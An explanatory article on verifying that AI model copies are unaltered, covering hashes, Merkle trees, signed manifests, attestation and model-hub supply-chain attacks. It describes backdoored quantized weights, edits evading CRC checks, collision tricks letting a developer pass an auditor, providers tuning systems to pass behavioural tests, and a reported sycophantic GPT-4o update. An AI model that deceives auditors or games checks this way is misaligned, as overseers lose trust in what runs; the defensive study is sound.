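# Verifying unaltered copies of an AI: cryptographic hashes, signed weights, remote attestation and reproducible builds

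## What it takes for two AI copies to be the same

A trained AI model is a set of computer files, which can be copied exactly, bit for bit. When two copies are on the same disk, a program can easily compare them by reading both and stopping at the first difference. Comparison is harder when one copy runs on somebody else's machine, or when its keeper has a reason to lie about it. Verifying a copy then means giving a distant party good evidence that it matches the *reference copy*, the standard for all the others.

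Most of the tools for checking whether two AI copies are the same come from ordinary software security. A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short *digest* that can stand in for the whole file. A digital signature ties a digest to whoever vouches for it. In remote attestation, a processor signs a report of what software it has loaded. A reproducible build lets outsiders compile a program's published source code and get the same program, bit for bit. People who call two AI systems "the same model" may be relying on any one of these tools or on none, and what they mean by "same" depends on which.

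### What is on the disk

Most of a model's bulk is its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Many developers publish them in a format called safetensors. According to its documentation on docs.rs, a safetensors file starts with eight bytes that give the length of a header. The header is text that lists the number type, shape and position of every tensor (a block of numbers), and the raw data follows it. Changing a single weight changes at least one bit of the file, but two files with identical weights can also differ, because the format permits blank padding at the end of the header.

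A working model needs other files besides its weights. In October 2025 the public release of OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b* included fifteen weight files and an index to them. It also included a tokenizer, which cuts text into the numbered pieces that the model works on; a chat template, which arranges a conversation into the single stream of text that the model reads; a two-kilobyte description of the architecture; and a 177-byte file of generation defaults. Contributors had edited the template and the generation defaults after the first upload, but not the weight files. One of the edits added a marker at which the model should stop writing, so copies downloaded before and after that edit could have identical weights but stop in different places. A separate folder in the release holds another set of weight files, packed into seven pieces, so even the weights released under this name have more than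 one set of digests.

Some of the small files are programs. The chat template of *GLM-5.3*, an open-weight model from Z.ai, writes a "Reasoning Effort" line into the prompt and sets it to the maximum unless the caller asks for low or high. DeepSeek includes folders named "encoding" and "inference" alongside the dozens of 13.9-gigabyte files of its DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Moonshot AI released *Kimi-K3* without a chat template and instead included Python code that builds the prompt. In July 2026 a contributor reported that a community-made template, uploaded hours after the release, did not reproduce that code's output byte for byte in any conversation that declared tools. The contributor was offering a rival template and so had a reason to criticize it, but a second user who had tested several community versions also found them weaker.

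A useful reference copy covers the whole release, usually through a *manifest* that lists every file and its digest.

### What running it adds

A user of a hosted model never handles these files, but sends text to a model name and gets text back. The answer depends on much besides the weights. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) lists system prompts (standing instructions the operator places before the user's text), tools, document retrieval components, misuse classifiers and safety filters, inference parameters, serving code, hardware, and the routing between machines. These, together with the numerical format and any memory of earlier conversations, make up the *serving configuration*.

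Providers change these parts on their own schedules, mostly for routine reasons such as maintenance and capacity. The weights can also change under the same name. Ristea and Mavroudis recount that in April 2025 users noticed GPT-4o had become oddly agreeable, which OpenAI traced to a training update and withdrew within four days. They also logged the system fingerprint, a label that OpenAI assigns and returns through its programming interface. Across 69,600 observations of six model names over two months, they found no name stable enough to serve as a reference, including the dated snapshots that OpenAI offers as fixed versions. A new fingerprint is a sign that something changed, but it doesn't show whether the change was to the weights or a server setting.

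The EU AI Act draws a similar line between the files and the service, treating a model as a component that needs further parts, such as a user interface, to become an AI system. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026), which examines the wording of such definitions, notes that the Act is meant to give model providers and system providers different duties. The wording nevertheless remains unsettled. For verification, it matters less than an explicit list of what the comparison covers.

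### Four claims

"It is the same model" can stand for any of four claims, and different tools support them.

| Claim | Main tool | What can still be wrong if the claim is true |
|---|---|---|
| This file equals the reference file | Digest, plus a signature that names the reference | The machine may be running some other file |
| This machine loaded that file | Remote attestation by trusted hardware | The program around the weights may do something unexpected |
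| Known source code produced the program that runs it | Reproducible build | The source may have flaws, or the operator may have changed the settings |
| The system behaves as the reference did | Replay of outputs, statistical tests | Behaviour may differ on inputs that nobody tried |

Two parties can use digests to check whether files match, but only if they agree on a reference digest, which they can establish with signatures. In a public-key signature scheme, the signer publishes a public key and keeps the matching private key secret. The signer uses the private key to sign a digest, and anyone with the public key can check that the holder of the private key signed exactly that digest.

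A valid signature doesn't prove that the signer was honest. Liu and Tsai (2026) point out in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* that people who run models on their own computers typically use a quantized version, a smaller file with the weights rounded to about four bits each, which a third party usually made. The developer signed the full-size original. The third party can sign the smaller file, but a dishonest one could add a hidden backdoor first and the signature would still be valid. The user's copy may then match its signed reference exactly, even though that reference contains the backdoor.

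Verifying that a machine loaded a given file requires a report from inside the machine, but the machine's operator may be the party under suspicion. A *trusted execution environment* (TEE) is a part of a processor built to keep the operator from reading or changing what runs in it. The processor takes a *measurement*, a digest of the software as it loads, and signs it with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), the remote verifier then checks that the signature is valid under the manufacturer's certificates, that the measurement matches a manifest it trusts, and that the report is fresh, using a one-time number called a nonce.

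The weights need their own measurement. The design in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) hashes them once at startup, reuses the digest for every later answer, and issues a separate statement that ties the model, the inputs and the system prompt to each output. Hashing once takes little compute, but the digest only identifies the weights as they were when loaded. After that, the verifier depends on the hardware to keep the weights in memory unchanged.

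Attestation identifies the serving program by its digest, which doesn't show what the program does. A program could load the right weights, hash them correctly, and still add an extra instruction to every prompt. If the build is reproducible, outsiders can read the source, compile it themselves and check whether the result has the attested digest. Without a reproducible build, they can confirm only that the program is the same one the operator ran before.

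Comparing the behaviour of two copies is less exact than comparing their digests. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) describes inference verification, which means confirming that a specific model, correctly run, produced a given text. Of the methods available, only zero-knowledge proofs, which let a verifier confirm a computation without repeating it, come near the certainty of a digest. The others range from replays that compare the model's internal states to statistical tests on many outputs.

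These methods also don't verify *semantic fidelity*, which people tend to care about most. Two copies have semantic fidelity if they behave alike and pursue the same goals, even if their bits differ. They have *bit-level identity* if they consist of exactly the same bits. Copies can have either property without the other. A good quantized copy may answer much as the original does even though its files are very different, and two copies with bit-identical weights may behave quite differently under different system prompts.

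### Accident and adversary

Copies can change through accident or tampering, and a defence against one can be useless against the other. Accidental changes happen when disks decay or bits flip in memory chips. Error-correcting codes store extra bits that let a computer find and repair a limited number of these errors. The simplest code repeats each bit. If each copy of a bit has a one per cent chance of damage, and the copies fail independently, a majority of three copies is wrong about three times in ten thousand.

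That calculation assumes that the copies fail independently. An intruder who can write to two of the three copies wins the vote every time. Checksums also fail against deliberate changes, because the formula is public and whoever alters the file can compute new check bits to match. NIST, the US standards institute, accordingly limits its glossary entry for *error detection code* to codes that detect "unintentional changes in the data".

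Liu and Tsai measured how well a statistical test can detect deliberate changes to a model's quantized weights. Computers that round differently can produce slightly different files from the same weights, so a checker has to judge whether a file's deviations look like rounding or tampering. When Liu and Tsai flipped four-bit codes at uniformly random positions, the test could distinguish the tampering from honest variation only above a threshold, which was as high as about 0.2 per cent of the weights. A targeted edit to the embeddings, the table that turns pieces of text into numbers, evaded the test. They conclude that a verifier should recompute the file and require an exact match.

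Behavioural checks are also vulnerable to a provider that hides its changes. Ristea and Mavroudis describe a provider that changes the system and then tunes the new version to match the old one's answers on the test questions it expects. A modest set of questions has a fair chance of catching routine drift, which isn't tuned to pass them, but it may catch nothing if the provider knows the questions or can guess them from public benchmarks.

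Designers of cryptographic hash functions assume an intelligent attacker who knows the function, chooses the changes and can try a great many of them. They aim to make it infeasible for that attacker to find a different file with the same digest. A mismatched digest shows that something changed but doesn't help repair it, so anyone storing files also needs error correction or a spare good copy. The digest must also reach the verifier by a route the attacker doesn't control, because someone who can replace both the file and the record of its digest can defeat the check without breaking any cryptography.

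### Why the question matters over long periods

An undetected alteration does limited harm if the developer will retire the model next year. It matters more if people mean to keep the model and its values for centuries. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that this will become possible with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a human.

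Their argument has three steps, the first of which is about storage. Writing preserves values poorly, because nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about a dilemma raised by a new technology. A stored mind, whether an emulated human brain or an AI that had spent a long time learning what its makers meant, could answer such questions.

A long enough error-correcting code can make the chance that small errors corrupt a stored message as low as desired, using only a constant factor of extra space. Computation needs slightly more redundancy. Several pieces of hardware perform each part of the work and pass on the most common result, and keeping the error rate steady over *w* operations then takes on the order of *w* log *w* operations. Both results require discrete numbers, which nearly all AI systems use, and errors that are roughly independent.

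A meteor or an earthquake can destroy nearby copies together, so the last step is to keep copies in many distant places and replace any that are damaged or lost. Finnveden and colleagues conclude that the only remaining threats are worldwide catastrophe and intelligent action. They claim that this is feasible and mostly leave aside how likely it is. They also grant that a system's goals can drift as it learns, even if its storage is perfect.

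The argument that accidents are not a serious threat looks sound, given the premise about AGI. Its weak point is the claim, in the last step, that events which damage many bits at once tend to be noticeable, because people see the incident or because the system breaks down immediately. Finnveden and colleagues set aside the alternative, "a surreptitious mutation that is only rarely relevant". That is reasonable for earthquakes, but an intelligent tamperer would aim for exactly that kind of change. Elsewhere in the document, their main answer to hostile actors is a dominant institution that watches everyone who might threaten it. Such an institution may keep outsiders away from the copies, but it would still need some way to find out whether an insider had already altered one.

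Formation Research, a group that works on the risks of lock-in, accepts the argument about error correction but sees lasting copies as a risk. If bad values could become permanent this way, it argues, people should have ways to interrupt them, such as adding random noise to an AI's weights while it runs or restarting it at intervals. A verifier who compared the noisy weights in memory with their reference digest would see the same mismatch as after an attack, because the comparison detects changes without judging whether they are desirable.

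Redundancy can even help a tamperer. Suppose someone secretly alters the copy at one site, and a flood later destroys the copy at another. If the keepers replace the lost copy from the altered one, they spread the change, and after enough repairs most of the copies may be altered. The keepers could detect the change when rebuilding by checking the altered copy against a digest recorded before the copies were distributed, provided the digest had survived and they still had good reason to trust it.

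## How a short digest can vouch for a file of weights

A digest from SHA-256, a widely used cryptographic hash function, is 32 bytes long, while a large model's weights can fill two terabytes. There are far more possible files than digests, so many files must share the same digest. A digest can identify a file only because nobody knows how to find two files with the same digest. Ordinary checksums catch accidental damage well but lack this property.

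### What a checksum catches

CRC-32, a 32-bit cyclic redundancy code, is a common checksum for files and network traffic. To compute it, a program treats the file's bits as the coefficients of a polynomial, divides this by a fixed polynomial of degree 32, and keeps the 32-bit remainder. If an accident scrambles the file thoroughly, the new remainder is close to random, so it matches the old one about once in 2³² (4.3 billion) cases. *Selection of Cyclic Redundancy Code and Checksum Algorithms* (Koopman, Driscoll and Hall, 2015) gives the same rate, 2.33 × 10⁻¹⁰, for an ideal 32-bit mixing function.

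CRC-32 catches every single-bit error and every burst of errors within 32 consecutive bits. Simpler checksums of the same length are much weaker. When Koopman and colleagues simulated two-bit errors in 1,024-bit messages, a checksum that combines blocks by exclusive-or missed about 3 per cent, and one that adds the blocks missed about 1.6 per cent. Both also miss any change in the order of the blocks.

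An attacker can get around CRC-32 because it is linear. *Intercepting Mobile Communications* (Borisov, Goldberg and Wagner, 2001) used this to defeat the integrity check in WEP, an early security standard for wireless networks. The paper gives the property as c(x ⊕ y) = c(x) ⊕ c(y), where c is the checksum and ⊕ (exclusive-or) gives a 1 wherever two strings of bits differ. The effect of an edit on the checksum therefore depends only on which bits the edit flips. WEP's encryption was linear too, so an attacker could flip chosen bits of an encrypted packet without decrypting it, then flip the right bits of the encrypted checksum to match.

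The same trick works on a file of weights. Flipping the lowest bit of a 16-bit weight hardly changes its value, but it flips a predictable set of bits in the checksum. After making the change they want, the attacker calculates which of the lowest bits in a few dozen other weights to flip to restore the old checksum. This requires solving 32 linear equations, which a computer does almost instantly.

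A stronger function would not have fully protected WEP. Borisov and colleagues also describe an attack in which the intruder injects a new message with its own checksum, and they note that this works against any function that uses no secret key. SHA-256 uses no key either, so it protects a model only if the attacker cannot replace the reference digest.

### Inside SHA-256

NIST's *Secure Hash Standard (SHS)* (2012) specifies SHA-256 and six related functions. The 2015 edition made no technical changes. In March 2023, NIST decided to revise the standard.

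The program first pads the file. It adds a 1 bit to the end, then enough 0 bits to bring the length to 64 bits short of a multiple of 512, and finally the file's original length as a 64-bit number. The text "abc" takes up 24 bits, so it gets a 1, then 423 zeros, then the number 24 written in 64 bits, for a total of 512 bits. Two different files remain different after padding.

Next, the program cuts the padded file into 512-bit blocks, each made of sixteen 32-bit words. It also keeps a 256-bit running state made of eight 32-bit words. Each word of the starting state is the first 32 bits of the fractional part of the square root of one of the first eight prime numbers. Such a simple rule leaves a designer little room to choose values that hide a weakness.

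The core of SHA-256 is its *compression function*, which takes the current state and one block and produces the next state. It first stretches the block's sixteen words to 64, making each new word from four earlier ones by rotating, shifting and adding. Then it runs 64 rounds, using one of these words in each. If the letters *a* to *h* stand for the eight words of the state, every round computes two temporary values:

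T₁ = h + Σ₁(e) + Ch(e, f, g) + K + W

T₂ = Σ₀(a) + Maj(a, b, c)

W is the round's word from the stretched block, and K is a constant taken from the cube root of a prime. Σ₀ and Σ₁ each combine three rotated copies of a word. At each bit position, Ch takes the bit of *f* if *e* has a 1 and the bit of *g* if *e* has a 0, while Maj takes the bit value that at least two of *a*, *b* and *c* share. Additions discard any overflow beyond 32 bits. Each word then moves one place along, from *a* to *b*, *b* to *c* and so on, except that the new *e* is the old *d* + T₁ and the new *a* is T₁ + T₂.

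Rotations and exclusive-or are linear, so if the function used only those, an attacker could edit the file and restore its digest as easily as with CRC-32. Ch, Maj and the carries in the additions are nonlinear, so the effect of an edit depends on the data around it, and the attacker can't reduce the problem to a few linear equations.

After the last round, the program adds the state it started from to the state it has reached, word by word. Without this step, anyone who knew the block could run the rounds backwards. The sum becomes the starting state for the next block, and the state after the final block is the digest. A 2-terabyte file takes 31.25 billion blocks, plus one for padding. Changing a weight in the first block changes the starting state for every block after it.

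Ralph Merkle and Ivan Damgård independently proved in 1989 that if two different files have the same digest under this kind of chaining, the compression function must have produced the same output from different inputs at some step. If the files differ in length, this happens at the last step, because the final block contains the length. If their lengths are equal, one can work backwards from the end until the inputs to a step differ while its outputs agree. Such a step must exist, or the files would be identical. Anyone who finds a collision in SHA-256 has therefore also found one in its compression function, a small function that cryptographers can study by itself.

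### What "infeasible" means

The theorem doesn't show that collisions in the compression function are hard to find. That is an assumption, as are the three properties that Dang (2012), in *Recommendation for Applications Using Approved Hash Algorithms*, lists for a cryptographic hash function:

- *Preimage resistance*: given a randomly chosen digest, it is infeasible to find any file that has it.
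- *Second-preimage resistance*: given a file, it is infeasible to find a different file with the same digest.
- *Collision resistance*: it is infeasible to find any two different files with the same digest.

"Infeasible" refers to the amount of work needed to break a property. A property has a strength of *N* bits if breaking it takes about 2ᴺ operations. For SHA-256, Dang gives 256 bits for preimages, 256 bits for second preimages of short files, and 128 bits for collisions.

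Dang aptly calls each of these an "expected property", since nobody has proved any of them for SHA-256. A proof would have to rule out every possible shortcut, including ones nobody has thought of, and mathematicians are far from being able to do this. Functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse are called one-way functions, and even proving that they exist would also prove that P ≠ NP, one of the best-known unproven conjectures in computer science.

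Cryptographers have publicly attacked SHA-256 since 2001 without breaking the full function, making progress only on weakened versions. A 2011 attack on preimage resistance, for example, reached 52 of the 64 rounds, under easier conditions than a real attacker would face. This is good evidence that SHA-256 is secure, but it covers only the attacks people have tried, and new ones could change the picture, as they did for the older SHA-1.

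### Which property a copy check needs

A stranger who wants to alter a published model without changing its digest had no part in making the original file, so they need a second preimage, which is a different file with the same digest. If they search by trial and error, each altered file has a one in 2²⁵⁶ chance of matching.

Very long files give an attacker a shortcut. While hashing a 2-terabyte file, SHA-256 passes through about 31 billion intermediate states. An attacker can look for a new beginning that leads to any one of those states, then attach the rest of the original file. The length field in the padding would normally defeat this, because the new beginning is unlikely to have the right number of blocks, but in 2005 John Kelsey and Bruce Schneier found a way to construct beginnings of adjustable length. Dang gives the resulting strength as 256 − *M* bits for a file of 2ᴹ blocks,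 and NIST's *Hash Functions* page has the same rule. That is 232 bits for a one-gigabyte file and about 221 bits for two terabytes.

The loss has no practical importance. A billion machines, each performing a billion compressions a second, would need about 10⁴¹ years to do 2²²¹ of them. SHA-512/256 avoids the loss by using a larger internal state, and it also produces a 256-bit digest. According to Dang, its second-preimage strength stays at 256 bits whatever the length of the file.

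Preimage resistance matters less for open weights, since anyone can already download a file with the right digest. It is useful when a developer wants to commit to weights publicly but keep them secret, because outsiders can't practically reconstruct the file from the published digest. The digest would, however, let someone with a leaked copy confirm that it was genuine.

A copy check needs collision resistance when the developer might cheat. Suppose an auditor tests a set of weights, finds them safe and publishes their digest. A dishonest developer could have prepared two models beforehand, one safe and one dangerous, and made many variants of each by flipping the lowest bits of unimportant weights. With 128 such bits to flip, there are 2¹²⁸ variants of each model. That gives 2²⁵⁶ ways to pair a safe variant with a dangerous one, so about one pair should share a 256-bit digest. The developer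 could send the safe model from that pair to the auditor and deploy the dangerous one, and every later comparison of digests would succeed.

This attack takes about 2¹²⁸ operations, far fewer than a second preimage. The billion machines above would still need about eleven trillion years. Dang advises judging a hash function by the weakest property an application relies on. By that standard, the hash provides 128 bits of security in an audit where the developer supplies the files.

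An auditor can remove most of the developer's advantage through a form of randomized hashing: choosing a random string after the weights arrive and putting it in front of the file before hashing. The developer can't search for a collision in advance without knowing the string. The string has to go in front because a developer can prepare two files that still collide when the same ending is added to both. The auditor must record the string with the digest, since anyone checking the deployed copy later will need it.

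### The birthday bound

Collisions are easier to find than second preimages because the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of files. If digests behave like random draws from *N* possible values, each pair of files matches with probability 1/*N*. There are *q*(*q* − 1)/2 pairs among *q* files, so the chance of at least one match is at most about *q*²/(2*N*).

That estimate is accurate while the chance is small. For larger *q*, one multiplies the chances that each new file avoids all the earlier digests:

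(1 − 1/N)(1 − 2/N) … (1 − (q − 1)/N) ≈ e^(−q²/2N)

If *q* values are drawn at random from *N* possibilities, the chance that two match reaches one half when *q* is about 1.18 times the square root of *N*. With 365 possible birthdays, a group of 23 people therefore has about an even chance of including two who share one. With 2²⁵⁶ possible digests, the square root is 2¹²⁸, which is why Dang puts collision strength at half the length of the digest.

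Short codes reach this limit quickly. WEP gave each packet a 24-bit number that was supposed to vary. There are 16.8 million such numbers, but Borisov and colleagues calculated that a device choosing them at random would repeat one after about 5,000 packets, or a few minutes of traffic. A collection of 77,000 files has an even chance of containing two with the same CRC-32 checksum.

Accidental collisions are not a realistic concern with SHA-256. If the world held 10¹⁵ distinct model files, the chance that any two of them shared a digest would be about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁸. An unexpected match is far more likely to come from a software bug or a mislabelled file.

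These figures apply only if people compare the whole digest, and many check just the first few characters. Eight hexadecimal characters hold 32 bits, so an attacker needs about four billion attempts to find an altered file that matches them. Each attempt takes little computation even for a huge file, because the attacker can vary the last few weights and reuse SHA-256's state from just before them. Dang requires a shortened digest to be at least twice as long as the collision strength it is meant to provide. Cutting SHA-256 to 96 bits leaves a collision strength of only 48 bits.

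### Hashing two terabytes in pieces

A model with one trillion weights at two bytes each occupies two terabytes, so hashing it at one gigabyte a second would take about 33 minutes. Extra processor cores don't speed up a single SHA-256 digest, because the algorithm must process the file's blocks in order. If even one bit is wrong, the digest won't match the expected one, but the mismatch doesn't show where the error is.

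A *Merkle tree* solves both problems. The program cuts the file into chunks and hashes each one, and these digests form the leaves of the tree. It then joins neighbouring digests in pairs and hashes each pair, repeating this level by level until one digest remains. This digest, the root, stands for the whole file. With chunks of 1 MiB (1,048,576 bytes), the 2-terabyte file has about 1.9 million leaves and 21 levels above them.

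Different cores can hash different chunks at the same time. Sixteen cores, each hashing one gigabyte a second, would finish in about two minutes if the storage could supply sixteen gigabytes a second. ParallelHash, a NIST standard function, also splits long inputs so that a computer can hash the parts in parallel.

The tree also lets a verifier check one chunk without the rest of the file. The file's holder sends the chunk and one digest for each of the tree's 21 levels. The verifier hashes the chunk, joins the result to the first digest and hashes the pair, then repeats this with each remaining digest and compares the final result with the known root. At 32 bytes each, the 21 digests take up 672 bytes, whereas a list of all the chunk digests would take about 61 megabytes. After accidental damage, the same method locates the bad chunk, so the holder can fetch 1 MiB from another copy instead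 of two terabytes.

The tree's format has to distinguish leaves from inner nodes, usually with an extra byte at the front. Otherwise, an attacker could present a node's two digests as a 64-byte chunk of data and pass off a shorter file as the original.

Spot checks take little computation, but they are weak against small edits. If an attacker has changed 1 per cent of the chunks, a verifier who checks 1,000 chunks at random will miss the change only about once in 23,000 tries. If the attacker has changed just one chunk, which can hold half a million weights, the verifier has about a 1 in 1,900 chance of finding it. A careful attacker would keep the edit small, so a verifier who suspects tampering should recompute the root from the whole file.

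### Fixing the bytes first

A matching digest is strong evidence that two files are identical. A mismatch doesn't necessarily mean that the weights differ, because a program can store the same weights in many ways. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format for weights, the number 1 is 3F80 in hexadecimal. In the 32-bit format float32 it is 3F800000, and in float16, another 16-bit format, it is 3C00. All three represent exactly 1, but files that use them have different digests.

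Converting weights from bfloat16 to float32 loses nothing, and converting back restores the original bits. Converting them to float16 instead can turn very small weights into zero and push very large ones out of range. Both conversions change the digest completely, so a mismatch doesn't show whether the conversion lost information. Even within a single floating-point format, zero has two representations, plus zero and minus zero, which compare as equal but differ in one bit.

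A file's digest can also change when the numbers in it don't. A program that loads a model and saves it again may list the tensors in a different order, add a line of metadata or change the padding of the header. Repacking the weights from fifty files into twenty, which engineers call re-sharding, produces files with new digests, so a list of digests made for the old set no longer matches.

The simplest remedy is to treat the published files as the reference and check them before saving them again. People who need to repack a model can agree on a canonical form. For example, they could sort the tensors by name, then hash each tensor's name, number type, shape and raw values in a fixed byte order. Re-sharding the model or changing the padding doesn't alter the resulting digests. A change of precision does, as it should, because rounding can change the model.

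A canonical form needs clear boundaries between its parts. If a program joins a tensor's name directly to its other details, "layer1" followed by "2" produces the same string as "layer" followed by "12". Writing the length of each part before it removes the ambiguity. TupleHash, another function on NIST's list, is designed to hash a sequence of strings without this ambiguity.

The verifier also has to trust the program that produces the canonical form. If that program skips a field that the loading software uses, two models that behave differently can get the same digest without a cryptographic attack. It is safer to keep digests of the raw files as well, and use the canonical digests to find out whether a mismatch comes from packaging or from the weights.

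### Weight files that can run code

All this assumes that a file's bytes determine the weights a machine loads from it, which isn't true of some formats. Developers who use PyTorch, a popular machine-learning library, have often saved models with pickle, Python's standard way of storing objects. A pickle file is a series of instructions for rebuilding the objects, and those instructions can import and call ordinary Python functions. Loading a malicious pickle file without restrictions therefore runs the attacker's code.

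Security advice about pickle usually concerns stolen data or hijacked computers, but the format also makes copies harder to verify. The instructions in a pickle file could check the date or the machine's name and build different weights accordingly. An auditor and a user could then hold files with identical digests and still load different models. A collision-resistant hash function can't prevent this, because the files are identical.

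Unlike a pickle file, a safetensors file contains no instructions for the loader to run, so any correct loader gets the same weights from the same bytes. PyTorch now restricts by default which functions a pickle file may call. This removes the easiest attacks, but the verifier still relies on the restrictions having no gaps, so safetensors is the better choice for a reference copy.

A verifier should compute the digest before any program loads the file, because code that runs during loading could tamper with the check. The loader must then use the same bytes that the verifier hashed. If it reads the file from disk again, someone with access to the machine can swap the file between the two reads.

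## Signatures and public logs that name the reference copy

A digest is useful only to someone who knows which digest is correct. Many programs fetch a model by name from a hub, a website where developers share models, without checking a digest. The name can later pass to a different owner.

When a publisher deletes its account on Hugging Face, a popular hub for AI models, anyone can register the old account name. Unit 42, a research team at Palo Alto Networks, found models whose publishers had left Hugging Face but which Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry still offered to customers. For each platform, the team registered an abandoned name, uploaded a malicious model at the old address, and gained access to the machine that ran it. It also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to models by names someone else could claim. Google now scans daily for models whose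 publishers have left.

Unit 42 advises developers to request a specific saved version of a repository instead of whatever version its name currently points to. That stops the files from changing later, but the developer still has to know the chosen version was genuine.

Criminals have also used lookalike names. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes a repository that copied the description of OpenAI's genuine Privacy Filter model almost word for word. The repository included instructions to run a script, which installed a program that stole passwords and cryptocurrency wallets from Windows machines. The attackers hid the script's malicious step in a function named as if it verified a checksum. The repository topped Hugging Face's trending list with about 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours, although HiddenLayer thinks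 the attackers almost certainly inflated that number.

An attacker may be able to replace a model without changing its name. Unit 42 found that Google's software for uploading models to Vertex AI used a temporary storage location with a predictable name and didn't check who owned it. An outsider could create that location first, receive the upload and replace the model. According to The Hacker News' *Google Vertex AI SDK Flaw Let Attackers Hijack Model Uploads*, Unit 42 saw no real attacks using the flaw, and Google has fixed it.

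If the real publishers had signed these models, anyone who checked for their signatures before loading would have caught the substitutes.

### One release, from hashing to checking

OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) is a format for signing a whole model release, from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, by Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, describes its parts. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) demonstrates the process on *granite-3.2-2b-instruct*, a small open-weight model from IBM.

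The signer deletes the folder that holds the repository's version history, which isn't part of the model. The signing program then hashes every remaining file and writes a manifest that lists each file's path and digest. It puts the manifest in a canonical form before signing it, because a signature covers exact bytes and a stray space would invalidate it. The manifest is tiny compared with the weights, so hashing the files takes nearly all the computation.

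The program saves the result as a separate file, called *model.sig* by default. This file contains the manifest, the signature, and whatever the verifier needs to check it, such as a public key or a certificate. Because the signature is kept separate, signing doesn't alter the model and works for any file format.

After downloading the model and *model.sig*, a user tells the verification program whose signature to expect. The program checks the signature on the manifest, hashes the downloaded files and compares each digest with the one listed. When Red Hat deleted the model's configuration file and ran the program again, the check failed with the message "Signature mismatch". The message is slightly misleading, because the files no longer matched the manifest but the signature on the manifest was still valid.

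A signed manifest specifies which files belong together in a release. If a publisher signed each file separately instead, an attacker could combine genuine files from different releases, such as this year's weights with last year's chat template, and every signature would pass. A manifest also lets a user check part of a release. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), gives the example of a repository that holds the same model in several formats. Someone who needs only the safetensors files can check only those entries.

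The manifest protects only the files it lists. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack through the templates and other small files that accompany a model. Publishers often sign the weights but not these files, because developers keep editing them. Signing the whole release and checking it when the model runs would block the attack, but the paper reports that open hubs rarely do this. Verifiers should also reject any file that the manifest doesn't list, since the loading software might read it.

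CoSAI recommends verifying a model straight after download and again just before loading it into memory. One reason for the second check is that an intruder can replace files in a local cache while the original repository stays clean, an attack described in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (2026). A user who checked only the download would load the altered copy without any warning.

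Checking a signature, even at the right time, only shows who vouched for the files. CoSAI acknowledges that signing doesn't guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness, and a publisher can unknowingly sign a model that somebody poisoned during training.

### Keys, certificates and accounts

A valid signature shows that someone used a particular private key. The user still has to confirm that the key belongs to the publisher. OMS supports several ways to do this, which differ in what the user must trust and what a thief could steal.

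The simplest way to sign a model is with a single key pair. The publisher keeps one private key for years and gives out the public key, which users must obtain by a route that an attacker doesn't control. Anyone who steals the private key can sign any model, and the signature will pass verification. The Stuxnet worm, discovered in 2010, carried valid signatures made with the keys of two Taiwanese hardware companies. After a theft, the publisher must persuade every user to stop trusting the key. Signatures made before the theft also become doubtful, because the thief can backdate new ones.

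A trusted authority can issue a certificate confirming that a key belongs to a named organisation. Users who trust the authority don't have to obtain each publisher's key separately. If someone steals a key, they can sign anything in the publisher's name until the authority revokes the certificate. A publisher can also issue its own certificate, but then no outside party has confirmed its identity.

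The user must also get the right certificate. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* tells users to download the company's certificate from the online service that hosts its model catalogue. An attacker who controlled that service could supply a false model, a matching signature and a false certificate. Users who had saved the certificate earlier, or compared it with a copy from elsewhere, would notice the change.

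Sigstore, a set of free tools for signing software, tries to remove the long-lived key. It calls its method "keyless" signing, although it does use a key for a few minutes. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains how this works for models:

1. The signer's computer creates a new key pair.
2. The signer logs in to an account with an identity provider, such as GitHub, which issues a token confirming the login.
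3. Sigstore's certificate authority, Fulcio, checks the token and issues a certificate that ties the public key to the account for a short time.
4. The computer signs the manifest, records the signature and certificate in a public log called Rekor, and discards the private key.

To check the model later, a user specifies the account and identity provider they expect. By then the certificate has expired, but the log entry shows that the signer used it while it was valid. A company can also give its automated training system its own identity, so that a signature shows which system produced the model.

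Keyless signing leaves the publisher with no long-lived private key to steal. But an intruder who takes over the publisher's account can still obtain a new certificate and sign a malicious model, so the signature is only as secure as the login. The user also has to trust the identity provider and Fulcio, which hold long-lived keys of their own, to identify the signer correctly. This is probably a good trade for a small publisher, since Sigstore and GitHub are likely to guard their keys better than a busy researcher would.

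No method of managing signing keys helps if an attacker alters the model before the publisher signs it. In the SolarWinds attack, discovered in 2020, the attackers inserted malicious code while SolarWinds was building its software, and the company then signed the result as usual. CoSAI cites the attack as a case of leaked signing keys, which is not quite accurate, and a short-lived certificate would not have prevented it. The same document rightly recommends signing as early as possible, because an insider could alter the model between the end of training and its publication. Google, which helped develop the signing software, says that its guarantee assumes the training system has not been compromised.

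### How a transparency log works

Rekor is a *transparency log*, a public, append-only record of signed statements that anyone can audit. Its design comes from Certificate Transparency, which records website certificates. The log's entries are the leaves of a Merkle tree, and the root digest identifies the entire history. As the log grows, its operator signs *checkpoints*, each containing the new root digest and the number of entries.

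An *inclusion proof* shows that an entry is in the log. The operator supplies the neighbouring digests on the path from the entry to the root, and the user combines them and compares the result with the checkpoint. The proof for a log with a billion entries contains about 30 digests, or 960 bytes. A Sigstore signature file comes with its inclusion proof, so the user doesn't have to download the log.

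Inclusion proofs don't stop the operator from rewriting history between checkpoints. A *consistency proof* shows that a newer version of the log contains everything in the older version, unchanged and in the same order. Suppose a log has four entries and its root is R₄. Two more entries arrive, and the digest of that new pair is P. The new root is then:

R₆ = H(R₄, P)

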